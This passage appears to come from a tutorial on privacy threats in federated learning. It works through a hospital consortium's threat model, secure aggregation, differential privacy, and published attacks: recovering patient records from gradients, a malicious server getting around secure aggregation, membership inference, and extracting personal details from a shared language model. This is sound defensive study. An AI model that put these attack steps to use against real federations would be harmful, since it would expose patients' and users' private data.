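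| Cloud company | The model and all messages to the server | The average, the server's software, the model it sends out | Follow the protocol and share nothing with other parties | Ignore information it is able to read, or never have a breakdown |
| Drug company | The finished model | Nothing during training | Keep to its licence, under threat of legal action | Resist looking for patients in the model |
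| Outsiders | Messages in transit | Messages in transit | Nothing | Anything |

The designer then works through the boundaries. The full table includes some measures against lapses that the trust map rules out, because these measures add little overhead and the assumptions may be wrong.

| Threat | Requirement | Tool or other measure | New party or assumption | Remaining risk, and who accepts it |
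|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company reads a hospital's update and reconstructs records | It learns only totals over at least five hospitals | Secure aggregation, or homomorphic encryption with one key that all the hospitals hold | Someone must certify the hospitals' keys | The company learns exact totals; each hospital's privacy officer |
| The cloud company sends out a false average | Hospitals notice a harmful change before the next round | Contract and audits; each hospital tests every new model on its own patients | An auditor | Small errors that the tests miss; the project's board |
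| The server breaks down | Training resumes within a week | Hospitals keep copies of the latest model; a second supplier stands by | The second supplier | Delay; the board |
| A hospital studies successive models to learn about another hospital's patients | One patient's record changes the probability of any outcome by no more than a set factor | Differential privacy: the cloud company adds noise to each total | The company must add the noise correctly and keep it secret | Limited leakage and a less accurate model; the privacy officers |
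| A hospital with faulty data sends a damaging update | One hospital can change the model only by a set amount per round | Data checks and a common limit on the size of updates | Each hospital must apply the limit to itself | Small errors that add up over many rounds; the board |
| The drug company finds out whether a person was in the training data | Known attacks do little better than guessing | The same noise, and a test attack before release | A testing team that sees the model early | Better attacks in future; the privacy officers |
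| The drug company passes the model on | Only the drug company uses its copy | Licence | A court that will enforce it | Nobody can recall a leaked copy; the board |
| An outsider reads messages or poses as a hospital | Only known parties can exchange messages | Encrypted connections, with a certificate for each party | The issuer of the certificates | Theft of a key; the security officers |
| A hospital infers from the length of a round that another one took part | The length of a round does not depend on who takes part | Fixed start and end times | None | The cloud company still knows who took part; each hospital |
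| Patients do not know about the project | Every patient hears about it and can refuse | Notices and an opt-out | None | A record may still influence a model trained before the refusal; the hospitals' boards |

The last column shows that hospital officers accept the risk of a leak on behalf of patients, who would suffer most from it.

The designer has to return to step 2 because of the fourth column. Someone has to issue the certificates, and the cloud company might offer to do it. A malicious company could then certify eleven invented hospitals and run a round with them and one real hospital. It would know the eleven false updates, so it could subtract them from the total and read the real one. The trust map includes the assumption that the company would not do this, but the hospitals can avoid relying on that assumption by having their own association issue the certificates.

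This also happens in published designs. *FuSeFL* routes clients' messages through a trusted party so that clients don't know which other clients they work with. The designer then needs to give that party its own line in the trust map.

Meeting a requirement may also reduce accuracy too much. NIST's team trained models on soybean and dog genes, with some clients holding about 50 records and others about 200. To reach at least 70% accuracy on the training data for all but the smallest client, the team had to set epsilon to at least 5 for soybeans and at least 20 for the harder tasks with dogs. With an epsilon of 5, one record can make an outcome up to 148 times as likely. With an epsilon of 20, the factor is 485 million, which is hardly a guarantee.

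Hospitals with so few patients would have to reconsider the design. They could let the drug company query the model instead of owning a copy, recruit more hospitals, or decide not to release the model. They should not assume that attacks are difficult. In NIST's 2025 exercise, a contestant built what NIST called a "highly successful attack model" with the help of GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that is now well behind the best.

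### What changes if the cloud company and one hospital collude

Now suppose that the cloud company and one hospital may pool everything they see, although both still follow the protocol. In the notation of Fitzi and colleagues, the earlier threat model contained the pairs $(\varnothing, \{\text{cloud}\})$ and $(\varnothing, \{\text{hospital}\})$. The new one contains $(\varnothing, \{\text{cloud}, \text{hospital}\})$ and is strictly stronger. Three rows of the table change:

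| Threat | Why the old measure is no longer enough | New measure |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company reads another hospital's update | With homomorphic encryption, the colluding hospital can hand over the key, and the company can decrypt every update. With secure aggregation, the two can subtract the colluding hospital's update from the total | Split the key so that no hospital can decrypt alone, or use secure aggregation with at least six hospitals per round, so that five remain after the subtraction |
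| A hospital studies successive models | The company can give it the exact totals, without the noise | The hospitals add the noise before they send their updates |
| A hospital infers that another one took part | The company can tell it who sent an update | Every hospital sends an update in every round, made up of zeros if it is sitting out |

Under the first set of assumptions, homomorphic encryption with a common key and secure aggregation were both acceptable. After the change, the common key gives no protection against the colluding pair, but secure aggregation still works with a higher minimum. A designer who compared the two tools only on speed might have chosen the wrong one.

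Moving the noise to the hospitals makes the model less accurate. The variance of independent noise adds up, so each hospital can contribute a share of what the total needs. The colluding hospital knows its own share and can subtract it, so the shares of the others must suffice. If all twelve hospitals took part in every round, each would add one-eleventh of the required variance $V$, and the total would be

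$$12 \cdot \frac{V}{11} \approx 1.09\,V$$

That is only 9% more than before. But a round may go ahead with as few as six hospitals, which leaves five honest ones, so each hospital has to add $V/5$. The total in a full round is then $2.4\,V$. Requiring more hospitals to be present would reduce the noise but cause more rounds to fail.

The dummy updates work because the cloud company can't tell masked zeros from a masked real update. They don't help a hospital that is offline, so its absence remains visible.

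The other seven rows stay the same because the colluding pair can read more but still does not tamper, and neither the drug company nor outsiders have gained anything. If the pair could also tamper, the designer would have to revisit the rows on false averages and damaging updates, because the company in the pair could no longer be trusted to report honestly on the hospital.

No single defence suits every federation, or even every row of this table. If all twelve hospitals trusted the server with their updates, they would not need secure aggregation, but they would still need protection against the drug company. If they kept the model to themselves, they could drop that protection, but each hospital would still need to protect its patients' data from the other hospitals.

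### How practitioners do it

In *From Pilots to Production*, Kotevska and colleagues recommend a three-part chain of evidence. A threat model lists the attacks and the sensitive assets. A control rationale explains why those threats call for the chosen tools. Before a model, its performance figures or its outputs leave a site, a release check establishes whether they are safe to share. The chain guards against choosing tools just because they sound secure.

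The paper's main example is the federation of the US nuclear-weapons laboratories Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Only model weights travel between the sites, through encrypted tunnels that the clients open. According to the paper, the surrounding controls and release reviews manage the remaining risk of sharing these weights.

Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* reports that executives at the three laboratories also made the sharing possible by signing a memorandum of understanding that covered data management and the transfer of weights.

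The system diagram in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) shows the server running at Sandia, which is also a client. Sandia's administrators can therefore see the weights that the other two laboratories send, unless another tool hides them. The client programs run on login nodes, the shared machines through which people access a supercomputer, so the other users of those machines belong on the trust map too.

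These laboratories can reasonably rely on an agreement because all three work for the same federal agency, but an agreement does not measure how much the weights reveal. Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated ways to measure this leakage in deployed systems of this size. Sandia Lab News also describes preventing the model from memorising data as a subject for further research.

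Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, takes a more standardised approach. GovTech's *Federated Learning Deployment Guide*, released in July 2026, is for federations of known organisations. Its chapter *Privacy and Security Controls* tells designers to state, for each trust boundary, what crosses it, who can access that information and which control protects it. A table then matches seven risks with controls:

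| Risk | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Attacker on the network | Encrypted connections on which both sides prove their identity; restricted network access |
| Unauthorised participant | A certificate for each client, which the operator can revoke |
| Honest-but-curious coordinator | Secure aggregation |
| Inference from the updates or the final model | Differential privacy where necessary; leakage tests |
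| Malicious or low-quality update | Monitoring; robust aggregation; rules on who may contribute |
| Compromised software supplier | Signed software; scans for known weaknesses |
| Misuse by operators | Minimal access rights; logs that nobody can alter |

The table is a better starting point than STRIDE because most of its rows name an adversary. GovTech also requires a record of which inference risks remain and who has accepted them.

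It still leaves gaps that the hospitals would have to fill. It assumes the coordinator is at worst curious, so the main table has no row for a false average. Inference from updates and inference from the final model share a row, although in the example the cloud company would carry out the first and the drug company the second. No row covers collusion, so a team that copied the table could choose homomorphic encryption with a common key to protect against a curious coordinator and not notice that one disloyal hospital could give the coordinator that key.

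For the record that the last step produces, *Privacy Foundations* offers a stricter format. Each claim must state the asset, the observer, the channel through which the observer might learn something, the disclosure that the parties permit, the guarantee and the evidence for it. The hospitals' first claim would read as follows:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | One hospital's update |
| Observer | Honest-but-curious cloud company, colluding with at most one hospital |
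| Channel | Messages to the server |
| Permitted disclosure | Totals over at least six hospitals |
| Guarantee | Secure aggregation |
| Evidence | A proof of the protocol, and a signed record of the settings in use |

Any empty cell is a remaining risk that someone must accept. In the paper's invented consortium, no tool protects the hospital's participation, so that cell stays empty even though raw records, updates and the released model each have their own protection. Kotevska and colleagues expect such a register to contain tens of claims, not thousands, because it groups observers into a few roles. Considering every combination of claims is much harder, since their number grows exponentially with the number of claims.

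The paper also recommends reviewing the affected claims whenever the system changes. For example, if one of the twelve hospitals leaves, the minimum of six per round becomes harder to reach.

### When a contract can replace cryptography

Contracts and audits work best where the party is known, has something to lose and would probably be caught, and where someone can repair the damage. The false average meets these conditions. Hospitals that test each model on their own patients would probably notice a harmful change, and could then return to an earlier copy and claim compensation.

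But the contract does little to deter the cloud company from secretly reading updates, because copying an update on its own server leaves almost nothing for the hospitals to find. Suppose reading the updates would earn the company $1 million, and a proven breach would cost it $5 million. If the company cares only about money, the contract deters it when the chance of detection is more than one in five. The actual chance is close to zero, so a higher penalty would hardly help. Compensation also can't make a patient's genome secret again.

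A contract also binds only those who sign it. An honest cloud company can still have a dishonest employee or suffer a break-in, and the thief will get whatever the company could read. Secure aggregation reduces what a thief can steal, which benefits both the company and the hospitals.

Audits have a similar limit. A successful test attack proves that a privacy claim is false, but a failed one does not prove it true, because a better attack may exist. An audit log can also leak information if someone copies it into a system that more people can read.

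Some requirements, however, need a contract whatever cryptography is used. No protocol in the table can determine what the drug company is allowed to do with the model, or require a hospital to correct its data. *Privacy Foundations* treats a data-use agreement as evidence of which disclosures the parties have authorised and which institution accepts the remaining risk, but not as evidence that no other disclosure takes place.

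## What follows if the server is not trusted with individual updates?

The twelve hospitals cannot rely on a contract to stop the cloud company from reading their updates. How much this matters depends on what an update reveals. With some models, the company could recover a patient's record from an update by simple division.

### Recovering a record from an update

Many neural networks begin with a fully connected layer, in which every unit (or neuron) receives the whole record. The neuron multiplies each item $x_i$ in the record by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and adds one more adjustable number, the bias $b$:

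$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

To train the model, the client computes gradients, which measure how the model's error $\ell$ responds to a small change in each weight and bias. If $c$ is the error's response to a change in $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = c\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell / \partial w_i}{\partial \ell / \partial b} = x_i$$

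Suppose a hospital trains on one patient, who is 62 years old, has a blood pressure of 140 and takes 3 drugs. If $c$ is −0.5, the three weight gradients are −31, −70 and −1.5, and the bias gradient is −0.5. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets 62, 140 and 3. If the hospital instead sends its updated weights and bias after one training step, the server can divide the change in each weight by the change in the bias and get the same values, because the step size cancels out.

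With several patients in a batch, the gradients add up and the division returns a mixture of the patients' records. Suppose a second patient is 40 years old and has a $c$ of 0.3. The combined gradient for age is −31 + 12 = −19 and the combined bias gradient is −0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives the server an age of 95, which is neither patient's age. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses the fact that the shares in such a mixture always add up to one (here 2.5 and −1.5) to narrow the search for the original records.

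*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) presents a way to separate the mixture. In the networks it attacks, each neuron responds only to some records. If another neuron responds only to the first patient's record, the server can recover that record exactly. It then runs the record through its own copy of the model, calculates what the record contributed to every other neuron, and subtracts it. In the example, this leaves 12 and 0.3, and dividing the first by the second gives the second patient's age, 40. Each recovered record can expose others in the same way.

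A server that only observed the updates recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128, and all 64 rows in a batch of tabular data. But the test network had just two layers and random starting weights, and the clients sent the gradient of a single batch.

### Larger models, and text

When the model does not begin with such a layer, an attacker can guess the data, compute the update it would produce, and adjust the guess until the two updates match. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this method on modern image classifiers and three object detectors. They concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable" in modern, performance-optimised configurations, even when the client trains on one image at a time. Their attacker already knew the images' labels, which strengthens the negative result. One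 detector became vulnerable, but only when clients trained it in a mode meant for making predictions.

The study leaves out malicious servers, attacks by division, and attackers who already know what the clients' data tends to look like. It covers only images, so it can't settle its motivating case, in which two Swedish healthcare providers had trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data-protection authority found that the weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project ended without an extension. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack succeeded on tabular data, the type that model used, so the authority had reason to be cautious.

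According to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), reconstructing training data from an update is much harder when clients take several training steps before sending it, as they do under FedAvg.

Language models can leak text in a similar way. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on 100 simulated users who adapted small language models with LoRA, a method that trains a few added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The attack reconstructed the texts perfectly or nearly perfectly, but they were only about 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) reports better results than earlier attacks on longer texts and larger batches. *TIGER* (2026) describes reconstruction from modern large language models as difficult, but warns that the failures of existing attacks may make the risk look smaller than it is.

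The hospitals train on tables with few patients each, so letting the cloud company see individual updates would be unwise. The risk is smaller for a federation that trains a large image model for several steps per round, at least from the attacks tried so far.

### How secure aggregation works

The server needs only the sum of the updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed a secure aggregation protocol for phones:

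1. Each client creates a masking key and publishes the matching public key through the server. Every pair of clients can then derive a secret number that the server does not know, and expand it into a mask as long as the update.
2. Each client also picks a seed for a personal mask. It splits the seed and its masking key into shares and sends every other client one encrypted share of each. Any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild a secret, while $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about it.
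3. Each client adds its personal mask to its update. For every pair, one client adds the common mask and the other subtracts it. The clients send the results to the server.
4. The server announces which clients have answered.
5. The remaining clients send it shares of the personal seeds of those who answered and of the masking keys of those who dropped out. The server rebuilds the masks it needs and removes them from the sum.

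In the earlier example with three hospitals, the patients stayed 10 days in total at hospital A, 12 at B and 30 at C. Let the hospitals calculate modulo 100, so that 99 is followed by 0 and every result lies between 0 and 99:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private value | 10 | 12 | 30 | 52 |
| Mask of A and B | +37 | −37 | | 0 |
| Mask of A and C | +85 | | −85 | 0 |
| Mask of B and C | | +64 | −64 | 0 |
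| Personal mask | +26 | +48 | +40 | 14 |
| Sent to the server | 58 | 87 | 21 | 66 |

The server adds up the three messages and gets 66. The hospitals help it rebuild the personal masks, which total 14, and it subtracts them to get 52. It cannot work out A's value from the 58 that A sent, because for every possible value there are masks that would produce 58. A second sum, over the patient counts, gives 10, so the average is 52/10 = 5.2 days.

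Suppose that C goes offline after step 2 and $t$ is 2. The server has 58 and 87, which add up to 45. It removes the personal masks of A and B and gets 71. This still contains the masks that A and B share with C, which C's message would have cancelled. A and B send their shares of C's masking key, and the server uses them to recalculate those masks, 85 and 64. It subtracts both and gets 22, the correct total for A and B.

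The personal masks protect a client that is slow but has not dropped out. Without them, C would have sent 81. If that message arrived after the server had rebuilt C's masking key, the server could remove C's other masks and read the 30. With the personal mask, the server gets only 70, which is 30 plus an unknown 40. An honest client therefore never reveals shares of both secrets for the same client.

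The protocol needs little extra bandwidth. With about 1,000 clients and a million numbers per update, each client sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. But dropouts greatly increase the server's computing time. In a test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 numbers each, it rose from 5 seconds to almost 7 minutes when 30% of the clients dropped out. A 2020 successor, *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, greatly reduced the work for each client in large groups.

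### What the protocol assumes

The threshold $t$ has to be high enough to stop the server from learning both secrets of one client. A malicious server could tell some clients that C has answered and others that C has dropped out, and so collect shares of both. Bonawitz and colleagues add a round in which clients sign the list of those who answered, and continue only if at least $t$ of them have signed the same list. An honest client signs one list, while a client that colludes with the server may sign two. With $n$ clients, $n_C$ of them colluding, the server can get at most $(n - n_C) + 2n_C$ signatures, and two lists need $2t$. The protocol is therefore safe if

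$$2t > n + n_C$$

For the twelve hospitals, this gives the following thresholds:

| Adversary | Smallest safe $t$ | Honest hospitals in the sum, at least | Dropouts it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious server alone | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Malicious server and one hospital | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Malicious server and three hospitals | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The hospitals earlier chose a minimum of six per round on the assumption that the server was only curious, not malicious. The three hospitals in the small example could not withstand any collusion with a malicious server unless all three stayed online. Even then, two colluding hospitals could subtract their own values from the total to learn the third hospital's value.

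The hospitals also need to know that the other clients are genuine. If the server could invent the other eleven, hospital A would send all its shares to them, and the server could rebuild both of A's secrets. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume a registry of public keys in which each client can register only for itself. Without one, the server has to be honest at least while it passes on the keys. A registry is much easier to set up for twelve hospitals that know one another than for millions of phones that can communicate only through the server.

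The protocol does not guarantee a correct sum. A client can send false numbers, which the server cannot inspect because they are masked, or disrupt the round so that it produces no result.

Finally, the sum itself may reveal private data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single curious client can recover other clients' sentences from the sum. The client compares the language model before and after a round to get the average gradient, then subtracts its own part. It works out which words the others used, assembles likely sentences, and checks each one against the gradient. When it finds a real sentence, it subtracts that sentence's contribution to make the rest easier to find.

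The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly and produced no false ones, in a setting where earlier attacks recovered none. Secure aggregation does not prevent it, because the attacker uses only the sum of the updates. But the attack assumes that clients send raw gradients after a single step and that nobody adds noise. Adding noise is the usual way to limit what a sum reveals.

### Homomorphic encryption and who holds the key

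With homomorphic encryption, a client that drops out causes no trouble, because the server simply leaves it out of the sum. But whoever can decrypt the total can also decrypt a single update:

| Who can decrypt | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The server | It can read every update, so the encryption protects only against outsiders |
| Every client, with a common key | One client that colludes with the server exposes all the others |
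| A separate organisation | It must not collude with the server, and must refuse to decrypt single updates |
| Several clients together, each with a piece of the key | The updates stay secret unless enough of them collude |

Splitting the key gives the best protection against collusion, but *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) argues that it is impractical at large scale because all the clients have to take part in demanding joint steps to create the key and decrypt the result. Twelve hospitals with permanent connections could probably manage these steps.

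Even then, a malicious server could present one hospital's encrypted update as the total and ask the key holders to decrypt it. The key holders can't detect this without proof that the server added up enough updates. Masking avoids this problem because a single masked update is useless without the others. It therefore suits the hospitals better, unless they want to avoid the extra rounds of messages it requires.

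### How a malicious server can get around the sum

Secure aggregation protects the clients' inputs, but each client calculates its input from a model that the server has sent. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can defeat this protection by sending different models to different clients. The server sends the normal model to the client it wants to spy on, and sends all the others an altered model that produces an update of zeros whatever data they have. If B and C contribute zeros, the total in the example is A's value, 10, instead of 52.

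The attack works regardless of the number of clients or the quality of the cryptography. Pasquini and colleagues point out that it would work even if a fully trusted third party calculated the sum, because that party could not know that the server had manipulated the inputs.

Clients might notice that their update is all zeros and refuse to send it, so a subtler version of the attack suppresses only a few of the update's millions of numbers. The server alters the target's model so that these numbers become non-zero only if a particular record is in the batch. In tests on batches of up to 128 images, this revealed with about 99% accuracy whether a given picture was present.

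Fake clients, known as Sybil clients, achieve the same result without altering the model, as in the earlier case of the eleven invented hospitals. Registered keys prevent this only if the registry rejects fake clients.

A server can also send every client the same harmful model. *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, by Suliman, Leith and Halimi, cites attacks that changed the model's structure and recovered up to 80% of the data from the sum of 100 clients' updates.

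### Consistency checks, group sizes and committees

Pasquini and colleagues propose two ways to make sure all clients have the same model. In one, the clients sign a fingerprint of the model they received and compare it with everyone else's. This usually takes an extra round of messages, which is a burden for phones.

The second solution makes the masks depend on the model and needs no extra round. Suppose A has the normal model, and B and C have the altered one. A still adds 37 and 85, but B and C calculate different masks and subtract, say, 12 and 50. The masks no longer cancel, so the server gets 10 + 25 + 35 = 70 and can learn nothing about A from it. Both solutions require a registry of genuine keys, and neither works if clients train on different versions of the model by design, as they do in systems that let them send updates at any time. Neither protects against a harmful model that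 all clients receive.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a defence against some of those models, which make many numbers in the sum come from a single client. The server learns a number in the sum only if at least $t$ honest clients contributed a non-zero value to it. However, clients have to reveal which of their numbers are zero.

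A minimum group size protects a client only if the others in the group are real. If 99 of the 100 clients in a round are fake, the real one has no protection. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) has clients audit a server that uses secure hardware, but notes that a malicious server might select only corrupted clients, including the auditors.

Other designs add parties that the server does not control. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest. In Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), *Willow*, the authors, who work at Google, keep a single server but add a committee. They wanted to avoid the waiting in the 2017 protocol: if ten suitable phones connect per second, it takes over 15 minutes to gather 10,000, and by then the first may have gone offline. Willow works as follows:

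1. Committee members called decryptors set up a key.
2. Each client encrypts its update, sends it to the server in one message, and can then disconnect.
3. The server adds up the encrypted updates.
4. If the server might be malicious, other members called verifiers check that it has counted each client at most once.
5. The decryptors give the server the key to the total.

In Willow, a committee member's work does not depend on the size of the model. For updates of 100,000 numbers, each client uploads less than 500 kilobytes. Willow needs a registry of keys only for the committee, which is far easier to maintain than one for millions of phones. It also has a variant with lower overhead for covert servers, in which the verifiers catch cheating only with a certain probability.

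Clients must instead trust that most decryptors and most verifiers are honest and do not collude with the server. Willow's security proof allows any number of clients to be corrupt, whereas the 2017 protocol limits that number, but the proof guarantees only that the server learns nothing beyond the sum. If all the other clients are fake, the sum still exposes the one honest client's update, and Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks remain possible. Pasquini and colleagues' attack also remains a threat, since it works even when the server learns only the sum.

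Later work has concentrated on efficiency. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce the committee's work, and *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) also lets clients communicate only once per sum. The 2017 protocol with signed keys and a comparison of models is probably enough for the twelve hospitals, which are nearly always online and know one another. A committee makes more sense for phones.

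### What users of Google's keyboard had to trust

Suliman and colleagues question whether federated learning adds much privacy at all when one company runs everything. They list five things that a client has to trust:

- The server follows the protocol.
- Nobody has designed the model to make reconstruction easier.
- The registry of keys is sound, although the organisation that runs the server usually manages it too.
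- Each round has enough clients, and none of them are fake.
- The software does not identify users or bypass the aggregation.

Researchers examined Gboard by intercepting the traffic from a Pixel 4a phone in 2023. Gboard's next-word model had a bias for each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary. The gradient of each bias is the probability that the model gave the word, minus 1 if the user typed it, so a negative value reveals a typed word. The gradient often stays negative even when it is added to others. For example, if the model gives a rare word a probability of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 positions and someone types it once, the total is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9.

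In the paper's simulation with a similar model, secure aggregation seemed to give no extra protection against this attack. When the model had no biases, the attack became less effective as the number of clients grew. The conclusion about secure aggregation is somewhat too harsh, because the sum still hides which user typed the word. But the simulation shows that a small choice in the model's design can matter as much as the cryptography.

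Gboard also sent Google records of its training activity along with device identifiers, which could reveal who had taken part. Phones could return the results of one kind of task, a check of whether they were eligible for training, without aggregation. Google's server decided which training group a phone joined, and the request for this setting included a code linked to the user's Google account, so the server could have singled out a person.

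The researchers found ways Google could have abused the system, but no evidence that it did. They argue that a company trusted this far might as well collect the raw data, keep it briefly in memory, train on it and delete it, with the same effect on privacy.

This comparison is largely fair if the server is malicious, but less convincing if the server is honest and someone breaks into it. An intruder who can read the server's memory sees everything users typed if training is central, but only masked updates and their sum if the server uses secure aggregation. The same difference applies to a curious employee who cannot change the software.

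Suliman and colleagues think fully protecting users against an actively malicious service is probably hopeless, and call for systems that require much less trust. Google's newer system partly addresses this by letting outsiders check which programs may process the data, although users then have to trust its hardware.

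## What follows if those who receive the model are not trusted?

Secure aggregation can stop the cloud company from reading one hospital's update. It does not protect against the drug company, which receives the finished model, or against the hospitals themselves, which receive a new version every round. Defending against these recipients requires output privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from the model itself.

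### Clients, analysts and the public

Clients see the model at the start of every round they join, so they can follow how its answer for one record changes over time. *United We Defend* (2026) tests seven attacks of this kind, some for clients and some for servers, and describes one that measures how steeply the model's confidence changes from round to round. The server can hardly catch a client doing this. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the client's messages follow the protocol, so a server that inspects updates notices nothing unusual.

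Analysts may see models from several training runs, and each one reveals a little more about the same data. This weakens protection by random noise in particular. If an analyst obtains 100 versions of a total, each with fresh noise, averaging them leaves a tenth of the noise. Daly and colleagues guard against this in the newer Gboard system. Suppose a program publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It is allowed to resume from a state saved after round 200 or later, but not from an earlier one, because it could then publish a second version of the round 200 model with different noise.

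The public may only be able to query the model, or may have all its weights. Someone with the weights can calculate exactly how well the model fits any record, query it without limit and train it further, but queries alone are sometimes enough for an attack.

### Was this person in the training data?

A membership inference attack determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Every patient in the hospital federation took the drug, so membership alone reveals a prescription and probably an illness.

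The attack is possible because models usually fit their training records better than new ones. But some records are easy for any model, and *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that simple attacks therefore raise many false alarms. An attack from 2022 called LiRA corrects for this:

1. The attacker trains many imitations of the model on similar data, some with the record and some without it.
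2. The attacker measures how confident each imitation is in the correct answer for that record.
3. The attacker checks which of the two groups the real model resembles more.

Suppose a patient had a bad reaction to the drug. Imitations trained on the patient's record give this outcome a probability of about 90%, and those trained without it give about 60%. If the real model gives 88%, the patient was probably in the training data.

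Recent studies contradict the most alarming claims about such attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used LiRA on language models of up to a billion weights. The attack worked, but in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated the attack's success. Standard measures against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) removed much of the attack's advantage without making the models less accurate.

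That paper also criticises tests in which half of the candidates are members. If an attack flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members, 91% of the candidates it flags in such a test are members. When only one candidate in a hundred is a member, that share falls to 9%.

The hospitals should still take the threat seriously. A model trained with many passes over data from a few hundred patients is more likely to overfit than one trained on billions of words, and an attacker may already suspect that a particular person took part. The attack in *Res-MIA* (2026) uses only the final federated model, so the attacker may not need imitations.

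A federation can test for such leaks before release. In *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for analysing biological data, each client may attack the finished model using its own records. If the model is too sensitive to those records, the client can block the release and leave the consortium.

### Recovering memorised text

Language models can also reproduce passages from their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave commercial models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, both from 2025, reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word. Most experiments recovered at most 10% of a book. Many copies of popular novels exist online, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would reproduce a medical note that occurs once in its training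 data.

An experiment with court records comes closer to the hospitals' situation. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five institutions that adapted a language model to legal texts over ten rounds. One institution followed the protocol but tried to learn the others' data. It collected the words just before names, addresses and other personal details in its own files and gave them to the shared model as prompts. The model's answers contained up to 56.6% of the personal details that only another institution held.

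The figure probably overstates what a real attacker would gain. Hu and colleagues checked the answers against the victim's records, but an attacker without those records could not easily tell real details from invented ones. Some answers may also have been lucky guesses, since names and birthdays are often common. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that extraction claims need a comparison with similar text the model never saw, to separate memorised text from text that is merely predictable.

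Changing the training method can reduce memorisation. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, found that LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten. But the clients in Hu and colleagues' study also used LoRA, and their model still leaked. Methods like this don't guarantee that a better attack will fail.

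### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy does offer such a guarantee. Let $A$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

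The same must hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The small number $\delta$ allows for cases where the first limit fails, and designers usually set it far below one divided by the number of people.

Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient took part. If $\delta$ is zero, then after studying the model the attacker can justify a probability of at most 73% when $\varepsilon$ is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 99.97% when it is 8. Real attacks usually achieve much less. The limits hold whatever the attacker already knows and whatever anyone later does with the model.

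Differential privacy does not hide general facts. If the model shows that a drug is dangerous for people over 60, an insurer can apply this to a 62-year-old whether or not that person's record was in the training data.

### Clipping and noise

The usual method for protecting a whole client adds two operations to each round:

1. Each client computes its update $u$.
2. If the update's length $\lVert u \rVert$ exceeds a limit $C$, the client or the server multiplies it by $C / \lVert u \rVert$. With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This is called clipping.
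3. The server adds up the clipped updates.
4. Someone adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve whose width is in proportion to $C$.
5. The server uses the noisy sum to change the model, and a running calculation keeps track of the total privacy loss over all rounds.

Without clipping, one client could change the sum by any amount, and no fixed quantity of noise would be certain to hide it. (Clipping also limits how far a malicious client can push the model.)

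In the earlier example, hospitals B and C subtracted their own 42 days from the total of 52 and learned that A's patient had stayed 10 days. Suppose the hospitals count any stay longer than 20 days as 20 days, and add noise with a standard deviation of 20 days to the total. When B and C subtract their own days, they now get 10 plus a random number that is typically around 20 in size, which tells them little about how long A's patient stayed.

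However, the noise typically makes the average over the ten patients wrong by about 2 days. With 10,000 patients, the same noise would shift the average by only about 0.002 days, so differential privacy suits large groups much better than small ones.

### Protecting a record or a client

A designer also has to decide what counts as one person's data. $D$ and $D'$ differ in a single training example under record-level privacy, and in all of one client's data under client-level privacy.

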